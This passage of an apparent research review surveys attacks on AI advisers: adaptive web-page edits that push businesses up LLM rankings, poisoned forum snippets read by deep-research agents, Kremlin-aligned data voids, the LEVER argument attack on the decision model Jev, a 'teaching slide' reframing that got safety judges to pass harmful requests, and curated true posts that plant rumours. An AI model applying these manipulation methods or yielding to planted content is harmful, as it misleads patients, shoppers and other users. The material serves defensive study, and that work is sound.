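The attackers in these tests wrote their text once, but Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, simulated an attacker who learns from failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced short ranked lists of restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours from saved web pages. The researchers picked a real business that the model had ranked last or left out, and a second model edited one page that already mentioned the business. The second model saw the new ranking after each edit and could try up to twenty times.

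The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of the 160 runs with the unedited pages. Only 12 of the 62 successes came on the first attempt, so a test with a single fixed text would have missed most of them. In the trials that covered all 23 editing techniques, no first attempt succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but 12 of 46 trials succeeded within twenty attempts. SearchGEO's zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is therefore weak evidence of how that model would fare against an adaptive attacker.

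The winning edits put the business first in 93.6% of runs with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet when each was replayed ten times in new sessions. Plain claims again worked better than commands. Statements or ready-made rankings in the page's visible text put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for instructions in the same position.

These figures come from four questions and eight saved sets of pages. Of the 124 trials, 32 used only techniques that had done well in the earlier trials. Caville and colleagues assumed, as SearchGEO does, that the adviser had already retrieved the page.

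### Borrowing a page that advisers already read

An attacker can plant false evidence on a page that already appears in search results if that page accepts contributions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied advisers that run many searches and write a long report with citations. These systems phrase their own queries, which an outsider cannot predict, but different queries on one topic often lead to the same forum thread or video. One system retrieved the same YouTube page for all eleven questions in a group of product comparisons.

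The researchers ran 176 questions on eleven topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For each system and topic, they found the user-written page that came up most often and added to its search snippet about thirteen words promoting an invented product. They made the change in their own software, so nothing false went onto the web. Unlike SearchGEO, this experiment measured both terms of the formula.

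| System | Page retrieved | Product mentioned, if retrieved | Product mentioned overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the systems read whole discussion threads, the added text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but the product still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports whose searches had returned the thread.

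These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The researchers chose each page after watching what the systems retrieved, while a real attacker would have to guess from public searches. A mention is also weaker than an endorsement. On the other hand, the researchers put the text at the end of the page's content, where it was least likely to be read.

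Exposure varied greatly by topic. For general questions about weight-loss supplements, no targeted forum page came up, probably because health authorities filled the results. The researchers then took posts from online communities about supplements and similar compounds with little evidence behind them, adapted them into 460 questions, and ran these through Co-STORM. The targeted pages came up in 21.5% of cases, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist. A patient who asks about a well-studied treatment is therefore better protected than one who asks about a fringe treatment, even if the adviser is equally likely to repeat false claims it finds about either.

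It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial products. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did not attack Gemini Deep Research or OpenAI Deep Research, because they would have had to publish falsehoods on the live web, which they considered unethical. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's.

SearchGEO assumes that attackers cannot use reputable sites such as Wikipedia. User-written pages weaken that assumption, because a comment benefits from the reputation of the site that hosts it. Moderators may delete the comment, and none of these studies measured how long such text survives. But on the Chinese Wikipedia, one editor's hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went undetected for more than a decade. After a draft of the deep-research study became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements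 recognised that they were already under this kind of attack and changed their rules.

### Publishing for machines to read

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme exposed operators who planted fake reviews online for paying customers. According to Luo and Chen, the operators could get an invented brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese AI assistants within hours. A television exposé shows an attack that worked, so we can't infer from this one how often such attacks succeed. But it does show that attackers can quickly meet both conditions outside a laboratory.

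The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. Nukta reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. Researchers call the suspected aim "LLM grooming": flooding the web so that false claims enter the text models train on or the pages chatbots retrieve. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes a test of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

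Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and its explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network, mostly while casting doubt on it.

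Nearly all of those citations came in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject with few good sources, rather than successful grooming. Their evidence counts against the idea that propaganda has become part of the models' general knowledge, since it would then also appear in answers to broader questions. It is much weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation through search, because a publisher can create a data void by inventing an event that honest outlets will not have reported.

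GDI, an organisation that studies disinformation, tested this situation in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). It built questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. GDI says Russia had not captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Asked eight times whether it had, Mistral gave answers ranging from confirming the capture to finding no evidence of it.

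The 70% includes careful answers, such as when Claude attributed the Volnoye claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, which is about what a good adviser should do. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers. Those shares of all answers measure endorsement better than the 70% does.

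Greene and Shapiro (2026) ran the largest of these audits, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, and found much lower rates. They generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Even on questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

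Two other audits from the summer of 2026 fall between these results. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported the claim, and another 31% used it without naming its source, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories from foreign states, but that the AI summaries above search results did so less often.

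The audits' results differ mainly because they used different questions. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to what someone reading about the war in Ukraine will encounter. GDI's figure describes the worst case, in which the hostile publisher is almost the only source on the subject. If, for illustration, one question in a hundred were of that kind, a model that endorsed the false claim in 34% of those cases would add only 0.34 percentage points to the overall rate. The average would look reassuring even though people who asked about obscure subjects would get bad answers about a third of the time.

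Access to live search probably widened this gap, because chatbots can now find fabricated reports of events they previously had no information about. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes a NewsGuard audit in which chatbots declined 31% of questions on controversial news in August 2024 and none a year later, once they could search the web. Over the same year, the share of answers that spread a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

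Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers matched to those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before, although 34 answers are too few to be sure. New sites can also look like ordinary news. NewsGuard found Microsoft's Copilot citing AmigoNews, an English-language site in a network of 13 fake news outlets, for the false claim that eight million people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president.

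Data voids can also occur outside politics. If the clinic gives its injection its own brand name, the clinic may be the only party that has written about it. The eight honest pages in the patient's search results discuss steroids and exercise but don't mention the branded injection, so they can't contradict a trial of it.

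## Arguments that change advice without adding facts

Even if the clinic published only facts that also appear on the eight honest pages, it could influence the patient through its view of which facts matter, what they imply for this knee and what "best treatment" means. Fact-checking cannot detect this influence, because people cannot settle whether a risk is "worth taking" by consulting sources.

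An argument that adds no facts can still improve a decision, as when a doctor points out that a patient has misread a scan report. To measure the harm such arguments do, researchers need a way to tell whether a changed decision is wrong.

### When a changed decision must be wrong

In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) addressed this problem by restricting what the attacker may write. They define a fact-invariant comment as one that is labelled as external and states no new fact about the case. It may not contradict the record, change the question, tell the model which answer to give or claim official authority. It may interpret facts in the record and draw on general knowledge.

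The correct decision is

D* = R(F)

where F stands for the facts of the case and R for the rule that the question sets, meaning its options and the standard for choosing between them. A fact-invariant comment changes neither F nor R, so D* stays the same. If a model decided correctly before reading the comment and differently afterwards, the new decision must be an error. Nobody has to judge the new answer on its merits.

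When an attack adds facts, an adviser may be right to change its recommendation, as it should if it learns that a patient is allergic to steroids. Wang and colleagues reran an earlier attack called JevOut, which changed 125 of 221 correct decisions, but 99 of those 125 attacks introduced new facts. A count of changed decisions therefore includes both manipulation and reasonable responses to new information.

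### Four points of attack

Wang and colleagues list four points, taken from argumentation theory, where someone can challenge a decision without changing the facts. The clinic could challenge a decision at each of them.

| Point of attack | What the comment does | How the clinic might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the facts | Changes the apparent weight or meaning of a fact in the record | Describes the average benefit of exercise as slight |
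| Inference | Adds a reasoning step, condition or exception | Argues that an average result tells one particular patient very little |
| Criterion | Reinterprets the standard that the question applies | Takes "best" to mean "quickest to bring relief" |
| Rival answer | Makes a wrong option look like the natural one | Presents the injections as the sensible middle way between exercise and surgery |

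None of these moves needs a false statement or a command.

### The LEVER attack

Wang and colleagues built these four moves into an attack called LEVER and aimed it at typed decision models, which return a structured answer instead of prose. Their main target was Jev, made by TypeSafe. Jev answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, a choice between named options with a probability for each, and a rating question with a score. Software can act on these answers directly, for example by sending a customer's complaint to a particular team. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe aims to train Jev so that answers given an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time.

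Injected commands have little effect on Jev. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) placed malicious instructions in text that Jev read before choosing a software assistant's next action. Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of 510 cases (1.8%). Adding an order to ignore all previous instructions cut this to zero. An attacker who could see Jev's probabilities and revise the text in response succeeded in only 3.5% of cases.

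The LEVER attacker can add up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each, but cannot change the record, the question or the labels that mark the comments as external. It knows the correct decision, can query the target model up to 100 times per case and sees the probabilities or score each time. A small language model writes candidate comments, and a separate verifier, without access to the correct decision, discards any that break the rules. The attack then builds on the comments that moved the target model's output furthest, and stops when the decision changes.

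One case asks Jev to rate a sarcastic film review on a five-level scale from 0 to 4. The correct rating is "negative", which covers scores from 0.5 to 1.5, and Jev gives the review 0.50, at the bottom edge of that range. Jev then rates the same review with two added comments that interpret the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys" as praise. The comments add no information about the film, but Jev's score rises to 2.01, which is "neutral". Wang and colleagues counted a change only if the answer passed the boundary by a tenth of the scale, so this score had to reach 1.9.

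LEVER attacked 216 decisions that Jev had made correctly and changed 75 of them (34.7%). A model not involved in the attack rechecked the successful comments and passed 65, for a stricter rate of 30.1%. The table compares LEVER with a much simpler attack, a single note in which an "observer" names a wrong answer as a personal opinion, without reasons.

| Type of question | Decisions attacked by LEVER | Changed by LEVER | Changed by a bare opinion |
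|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 91 | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Judgements about a long story | 67 | 65.7% | 50.0% |
| Ratings of film reviews | 58 | 19.0% | 5.3% |
| All | 216 | 34.7% | 17.1% |

With the stories, an outsider's unsupported opinion changed half of Jev's correct answers, so the reasons seem to have added only about 16 points. With the passages, an unsupported opinion changed no answers, so the whole effect came from the argument. A test on 59 cases also suggests that the kind of argument matters. When the researchers replaced the four moves with a general request to write something persuasive, successes fell from 21 to 5.

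Reinterpreting the criterion was the most effective move and accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. Few questions specify how their criterion applies to every case. A patient who asks for the "best" treatment has not said whether that means the safest, the cheapest or the quickest, so the clinic can choose the meaning. Wang and colleagues recommend writing explicit thresholds and definitions into the question, which leaves less to interpret.

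A better-equipped attacker could probably exceed the 34.7%, because LEVER's writer was Gemma4-12B, a small model. On the 59 cases, comments that passed the recheck changed 34% of decisions with that writer and 58% with a stronger one.

The proof that every change is an error assumes that each question had one right answer, which is open to doubt. Two graduate students audited 90 successful attacks, 30 from each of three methods. They agreed well on whether the added text contained a new fact (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but little better than chance on whether it would change the correct decision (0.08, and 0.14 after clearer instructions). Reasonable readers can differ by one level on a sarcastic review, so moving a rating from "negative" to "neutral" is a mild error. This objection applies less to the yes-or-no questions, and LEVER still changed 22% of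 those answers. A critic might also object that reinterpreting a criterion amounts to editing the question. Without such reinterpretation, LEVER changed 15 of 58 decisions instead of 20.

A filter that reads the comments has little basis for flagging them, because they contain no false statements or orders. Wang and colleagues propose a defence, the Provenance Gate, that ignores the comments' content and checks what the model decides without them.

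### From typed answers to written advice

Wang and colleagues tested only typed models. On five other models, LEVER changed 47% to 67% of the correct decisions in cases that Jev had also answered correctly. In the same cases, it changed 15% to 31% of Jev's decisions. Three of the five are versions of one small model, the largest with 9 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the leading systems.

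LEVER's success rate is also only loosely comparable with the 1.8% for injected commands. Wu and Lim's attacker had to make Jev choose one particular action, while LEVER succeeds with any wrong answer. The cases were different, and LEVER could add several comments and search for the best ones. The size of the gap therefore means little, though its direction agrees with the experiments on planted evidence, in which claims worked better than orders.

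*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacks on Jev and on general-purpose language models acting as safety judges. One attack added a sentence to a harmful request, asking only for an explanation of why someone might make such a request, for a teaching slide. With that sentence added, Jev let through 9% of the requests it had previously blocked, compared with 56% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting such a message through is not necessarily a mistake, because the message asks for something milder. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a change of framing sways models that write prose less than it sways Jev.

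Jev did worse at recognising phishing emails, a task that depends on weighing the sender, links, urgency and tone together. Without any attack, it caught 62% of them, while three open-weight judges caught 77% to 81%. When forged verdicts were added to the emails it had flagged, it let 19% to 29% of them through, although the same forgeries never worked when it moderated harmful requests. LEVER shows a similar pattern, in which judgements about a long story are much easier to change than answers about a passage. Choosing a treatment or shortlisting candidates is more like judging the story than answering questions about a passage.

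Written advice differs from a typed answer in ways that could help either the patient or the attacker. An adviser that writes prose can tell the patient that an outsider disputes the usual reading of the evidence, which a single score cannot express. It also rarely shows an attacker the probabilities that guided LEVER's search, though anyone can test wording on a public chatbot. In the earlier résumé experiment, bare praise worked about as well as a command on DeepSeek-V3.2, which is a small piece of direct evidence.

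### Recognising a bad suggestion and following it anyway

Robinson and colleagues tested models that reason in prose, with a second model supplying the arguments. The first version of their study, from February 2026, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares and can get a box permanently stuck. Five models took turns as player and adviser. The adviser received the solution from a planning program, so that its persuasiveness would not depend on its skill at the puzzle. It then tried either to help the player or to make the player fail by trapping a box or wasting the limited moves.

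The researchers scored persuasion as the share of games in which suggestions changed the outcome as intended, excluding games where the player would have reached that outcome anyway. They scored each player's vigilance on a scale from −1 to 1. The score rose when the player followed good suggestions or ignored bad ones, and fell when the player did the reverse.

| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Persuasion | Vigilance | Vigilance when warned |
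|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 0.64 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 0.46 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill, persuasion and vigilance are separate abilities. The best evidence for separating skill from vigilance is that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both solved nearly every puzzle alone but ended up at opposite ends of the vigilance scale. The evidence for separating persuasion from vigilance is weaker, because the three most persuasive models were also the three most vigilant, and five models are too few to establish a pattern either way. Claude Sonnet 4 often gave helpful hints when told to mislead, so its low persuasion score may partly reflect unwillingness to do so.

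Players that solved a puzzle despite malicious suggestions wrote more reasoning than when they worked alone. Players that could solve a puzzle alone but failed after bad suggestions generally wrote less, as if the suggestions had replaced their own planning.

The October 2026 version tested six newer models on the browsing, shopping and code-review tasks mentioned earlier. In the browsing tasks, the model had to find a safe download of a video game demo among links that led to scams and viruses. In the shopping tasks, it had to pick the best of several listings for a product such as a car or computer. In the code-review tasks, it chose which of several proposed changes to merge into a program, and a poor choice could leave a security hole.

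| Task | Number of tasks | Solved alone | With malicious suggestions | With helpful suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online purchases | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code changes | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |

The average fall of 40.6 points gives the three kinds of task equal weight, although web navigation has only four examples. If every task counts equally, the fall is about 38 points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in web navigation, where each task is worth 25 points, but only from 70% to 60% on code.

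In one shopping task, the same price was used to support opposite arguments. Among listings for a 1969 car, one convertible cost about half as much as some of the others. The helpful suggestion treated this price as a reason for caution, while the malicious one promoted the convertible as excellent value. Unlike LEVER, the experiment did not separate argument from false claims, so false claims may account for some of the 40.6 points.

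When asked to evaluate suggestions, the models could tell good ones from bad, but this ability did not track how well they resisted the bad ones. Grok 4.5 rated the malicious suggestions at −0.63 on average, nearly the harshest rating of the six models, and still solved only 30% of the tasks when it received them. Across all six models, malicious suggestions about code got the mildest ratings (−0.32), yet performance fell least on code. The models apparently did not use their own evaluations when they chose. Robinson and colleagues therefore built a defence, the vigilance harness, that makes the model evaluate its options before it acts.

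The six newer models also played Sokoban. Malicious suggestions cut their success by 20 points on average, though Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-27B did no worse. Success therefore fell least in Sokoban and coding, where a model can check a suggestion against the board or the program, and most in shopping and web navigation, where it has to judge how trustworthy a listing or link looks. There are too few tasks to be sure of this pattern, but Jev's results also suggest it.

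### True statements chosen to mislead

A hostile writer can also mislead by selecting and arranging only true facts so that the reader draws a false conclusion. Reports of delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers may suggest that an airport has closed, although none of them shows that it has. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* and test the method on 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter.

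For each rumour, GPT-4.1-mini picked material from true reports of the same event and arranged it as a series of short posts. It was allowed to make the rumour seem plausible but not to state it as fact, and it checked each post against the source reports. A second model read the posts and wrote down its conclusions. Only then did it see the rumour and decide whether the posts supported it. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The second model concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that he was the first victim, which no post had established.

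Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. Most of the models were old or small, including GPT-4o, several Claude Haiku models and open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so a model that accepted one could be right about the event, but it was still wrong to treat the posts as proof.

For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure, in which one role drafted, another ordered the posts and a third demanded revisions, compared with 26.8% when a single prompt did everything at once.

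Second opinions helped little. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model, which read the posts and all five reports, accepted 58% to 70%. The five copies had all read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

These models saw only what the attacker selected. The patient's adviser also has eight honest pages, which may supply what the clinic leaves out. Hu and colleagues' rates therefore apply best where one party controls most of the material, as with a complaint, a reference or a branded treatment that nobody else has written about.

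Hu and colleagues built a monitor that warns the model when posts promote a claim but none directly supports it, a problem that fact-checking each post would miss. With the warning and a new option to answer "uncertain", the share of correct decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models. Part of that gain may come from greater caution, because "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour and the comparison runs did not offer it. The monitor found direct support for only 39% of the true claims in the main test, so it would probably also cast doubt on many of the other true claims. It examines posts one at a time, so it cannot recognise a conclusion that follows only from several of them together, such as a plane's rapid descent worked out from two altitude readings.

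## How people act on advice that has been corrupted

If the adviser endorses the clinic's injections, only the patient can still stop the mistake. Courts, hospitals and employers that use advisers also rely on a person to read the recommendation before acting on it, and some laws require this (see a later section). This safeguard works only if that person rejects bad advice much more often than good advice.

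### What a summary leaves out

Endorsement hides the seller's interest, as described earlier, and a summary can hide other warning signs. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) contrasts a list of search results, which users evaluate for themselves, with a generated summary that merges several sources into one answer. The summary leaves out a page's unfamiliar address and odd layout, and it hides any disagreement between the pages unless the adviser reports it.

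The patient could find these clues by opening the cited pages, but people rarely do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 US adults, who made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of the searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of those that didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary about 1% of the time. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and someone choosing a treatment may well check more. Still, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that references increase people's trust in AI search results, and if so few readers open them, most of that extra trust can't come from checking.

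Chatbot summaries can change people's decisions even without an attacker. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which chatbots changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of their summaries. Seventy people then read either original reviews or summaries. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that readers of the originals would have bought the product in 52% of cases, compared with 84% for readers of the summaries. That is a rise of 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, though the university describes it as "32% more likely". The researchers used only very positive or very negative reviews, so the effect could be smaller for ordinary reviews.

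### Trust earned on other questions

An attacker who corrupts one answer benefits from the adviser's earlier good answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student, who learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

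After four correct answers, the model persuaded 96% of the 24 students whose correct answer it opposed. After four wrong answers, it still persuaded students in 61% of the final discussions. Students were easy to sway on the final question because the researchers had chosen one that each student was unsure about. The discussions raised average confidence on that question from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

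Students in that experiment could learn from truthful feedback. Across the whole series of four experiments, with feedback, people followed the consistently correct adviser 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the correct adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so they had not learned which to trust.

The knee patient is in the second situation. If the injections don't work, the patient won't find out whether exercise would have, and because arthritis pain comes and goes, it is hard to tell whether the injections worked at all. Feedback about the adviser's other answers could make things worse, since the patient will have learned to trust an adviser that is right about everything except the clinic.

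People who do notice an error are unlikely to suspect an attack. Students who had dealt with the consistently wrong adviser rated accidental error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). A patient who catches the adviser overselling the injections may therefore assume it made an ordinary mistake and never report the page that caused it.

GPT-4.5 had been instructed to persuade, and a model misled by a false page may argue less forcefully. The students also had nothing at stake. However, the instructions had warned them that the adviser might be wrong. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence that warning users about a system's sycophancy changes their opinion of it but doesn't reliably reduce its influence on them.

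### Good explanations of wrong answers

Most advisers give reasons, which should help readers find mistakes. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied what it calls adversarial explanation attacks, in which an attacker controls the wording of those reasons. The attacker might alter the adviser's instructions or intercept its text on the way to the user. The clinic can do neither, but it may not need to, because an adviser that has accepted the clinic's claim will explain it in the same expert tone as everything else.

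The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 exam questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an answer and a short explanation by Llama-3.3-70B. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what the rating was based on.

| Ratings | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
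|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

The near-identical trust in right and wrong answers that Fan and colleagues emphasise appears only in the first row. That row covers about 65% of the ratings and leaves out anyone who recognised an error and gave their own knowledge as the reason. In the rows for whole subjects, which include these people, participants could tell right from wrong answers in law and mathematics but trusted the wrong answers more in medicine and business.

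The most convincing explanations combined statistics or citations with a neutral tone. Emotional appeals and flattery generally did worse. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, also found that authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effect. Jones and colleagues instead found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, perhaps because their adviser held a conversation and could respond to what each person said.

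Fan's participants reported their trust but made no decisions, and none took part as professionals. The study also mainly compares well-explained wrong answers with well-explained right ones, so it shows that people often can't tell them apart but is weaker evidence of how much an attacker gains by rewording an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of answers from that of explanations in an experiment with 27 people solving visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate, and then seeing its explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

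### Poisoned sources and a slanted adviser

*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, followed an attack from the source to the final decision. People and AI agents made decisions in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answer. Some had help from a neutral retrieval system, and others from a manipulated one. The manipulated system had poisoned sources and a system prompt instructing it to reframe the evidence it retrieved.

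Manipulation lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents, though the typical loss may have been smaller. These figures are too high for the clinic, which is an outside writer and can plant a source but can't edit the operator's instructions. They better fit a dishonest operator or an intruder who has broken into the operator's software.

Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised the manipulation, and people raised false alarms 30% of the time. If one system in twenty were manipulated, people with these detection rates would correctly suspect 3% of all systems and wrongly suspect 28.5%, so fewer than one in ten of their suspicions would be right. Agents would do worse, with a false-alarm rate of 48%.

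The smaller loss for agents may be a reason to let an agent decide instead of a person. Agents also corrected their initial decisions far more often when they received new evidence (93%, compared with 40% for people), but this readiness to change course is an advantage only if the new evidence is honest. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) found that agents were easier to steer than people in a game of choosing between baskets of prizes. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, people accepted a default basket about 88% of the time and several models 99% to 100% of the time. Many models also accepted randomly suggested baskets much more often than people did.

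### Expertise and effort

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes in its review of earlier research. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by booking the injections. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the adviser leaves out the clinic's list of patients who should not have the injections, a patient on that list may never think to ask whether they should have them.

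Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. Older studies of clinical software found a smaller effect. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%.

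Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors still follow bad advice when consulting the model is optional. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, and about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT on the six invented cases. Doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had none.

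*Stuck on Suggestions* finds the evidence on time pressure inconclusive, so it is unclear whether giving people more time would help. The effort of checking may matter more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. *Trusting the Tool* cites a related finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A lawyer needs only a minute or two to look up a case that the adviser cites, but the patient would have more trouble finding out whether the clinic's trial ever took place.

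### When the sources are visible

Showing an adviser's sources should make its advice easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians and an adviser called CORA, which cites passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

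The table shows what they did when they and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician saw a supporting passage | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer that seemed to lack support, which is good evidence that people can catch bad advice. When the wrong answer seemed supported, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the supporting passages were not randomly assigned. Physicians who were already wavering may have judged the passages more generously.

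A rise in average accuracy can coexist with serious vulnerability to attack. Let p be the share of questions that physicians answer correctly alone and a the share that the adviser answers correctly. In Chanda's study, physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and abandoned a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where the adviser was wrong. If the two make their mistakes independently, and physicians change their answers only in these cases, then

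change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a × 0.643 − p × (1 − a) × 0.354.

When p is 0.708, the change is positive if the adviser is right more than about 57% of the time, so an adviser that attackers corrupt in one case out of twenty could still raise average accuracy considerably. But an attacker who chooses the questions cares only about accuracy on those questions. If physicians kept their right answers at the rate in the bottom left of the table, their accuracy on the corrupted questions would fall from 71% to about 25%.

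Hostile pages might be harder to resist than CORA's mistakes. When CORA was wrong, the guidelines and the textbook could not really have supported its answer, so a more careful reader could have found the mismatch. A patient who opens the link to the clinic's page will find that it does contain what the adviser attributes to it, so the patient has to ask who wrote the page. The study can't show whether asking that would have helped physicians, because Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the sources.

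### Giving an instruction or describing the case

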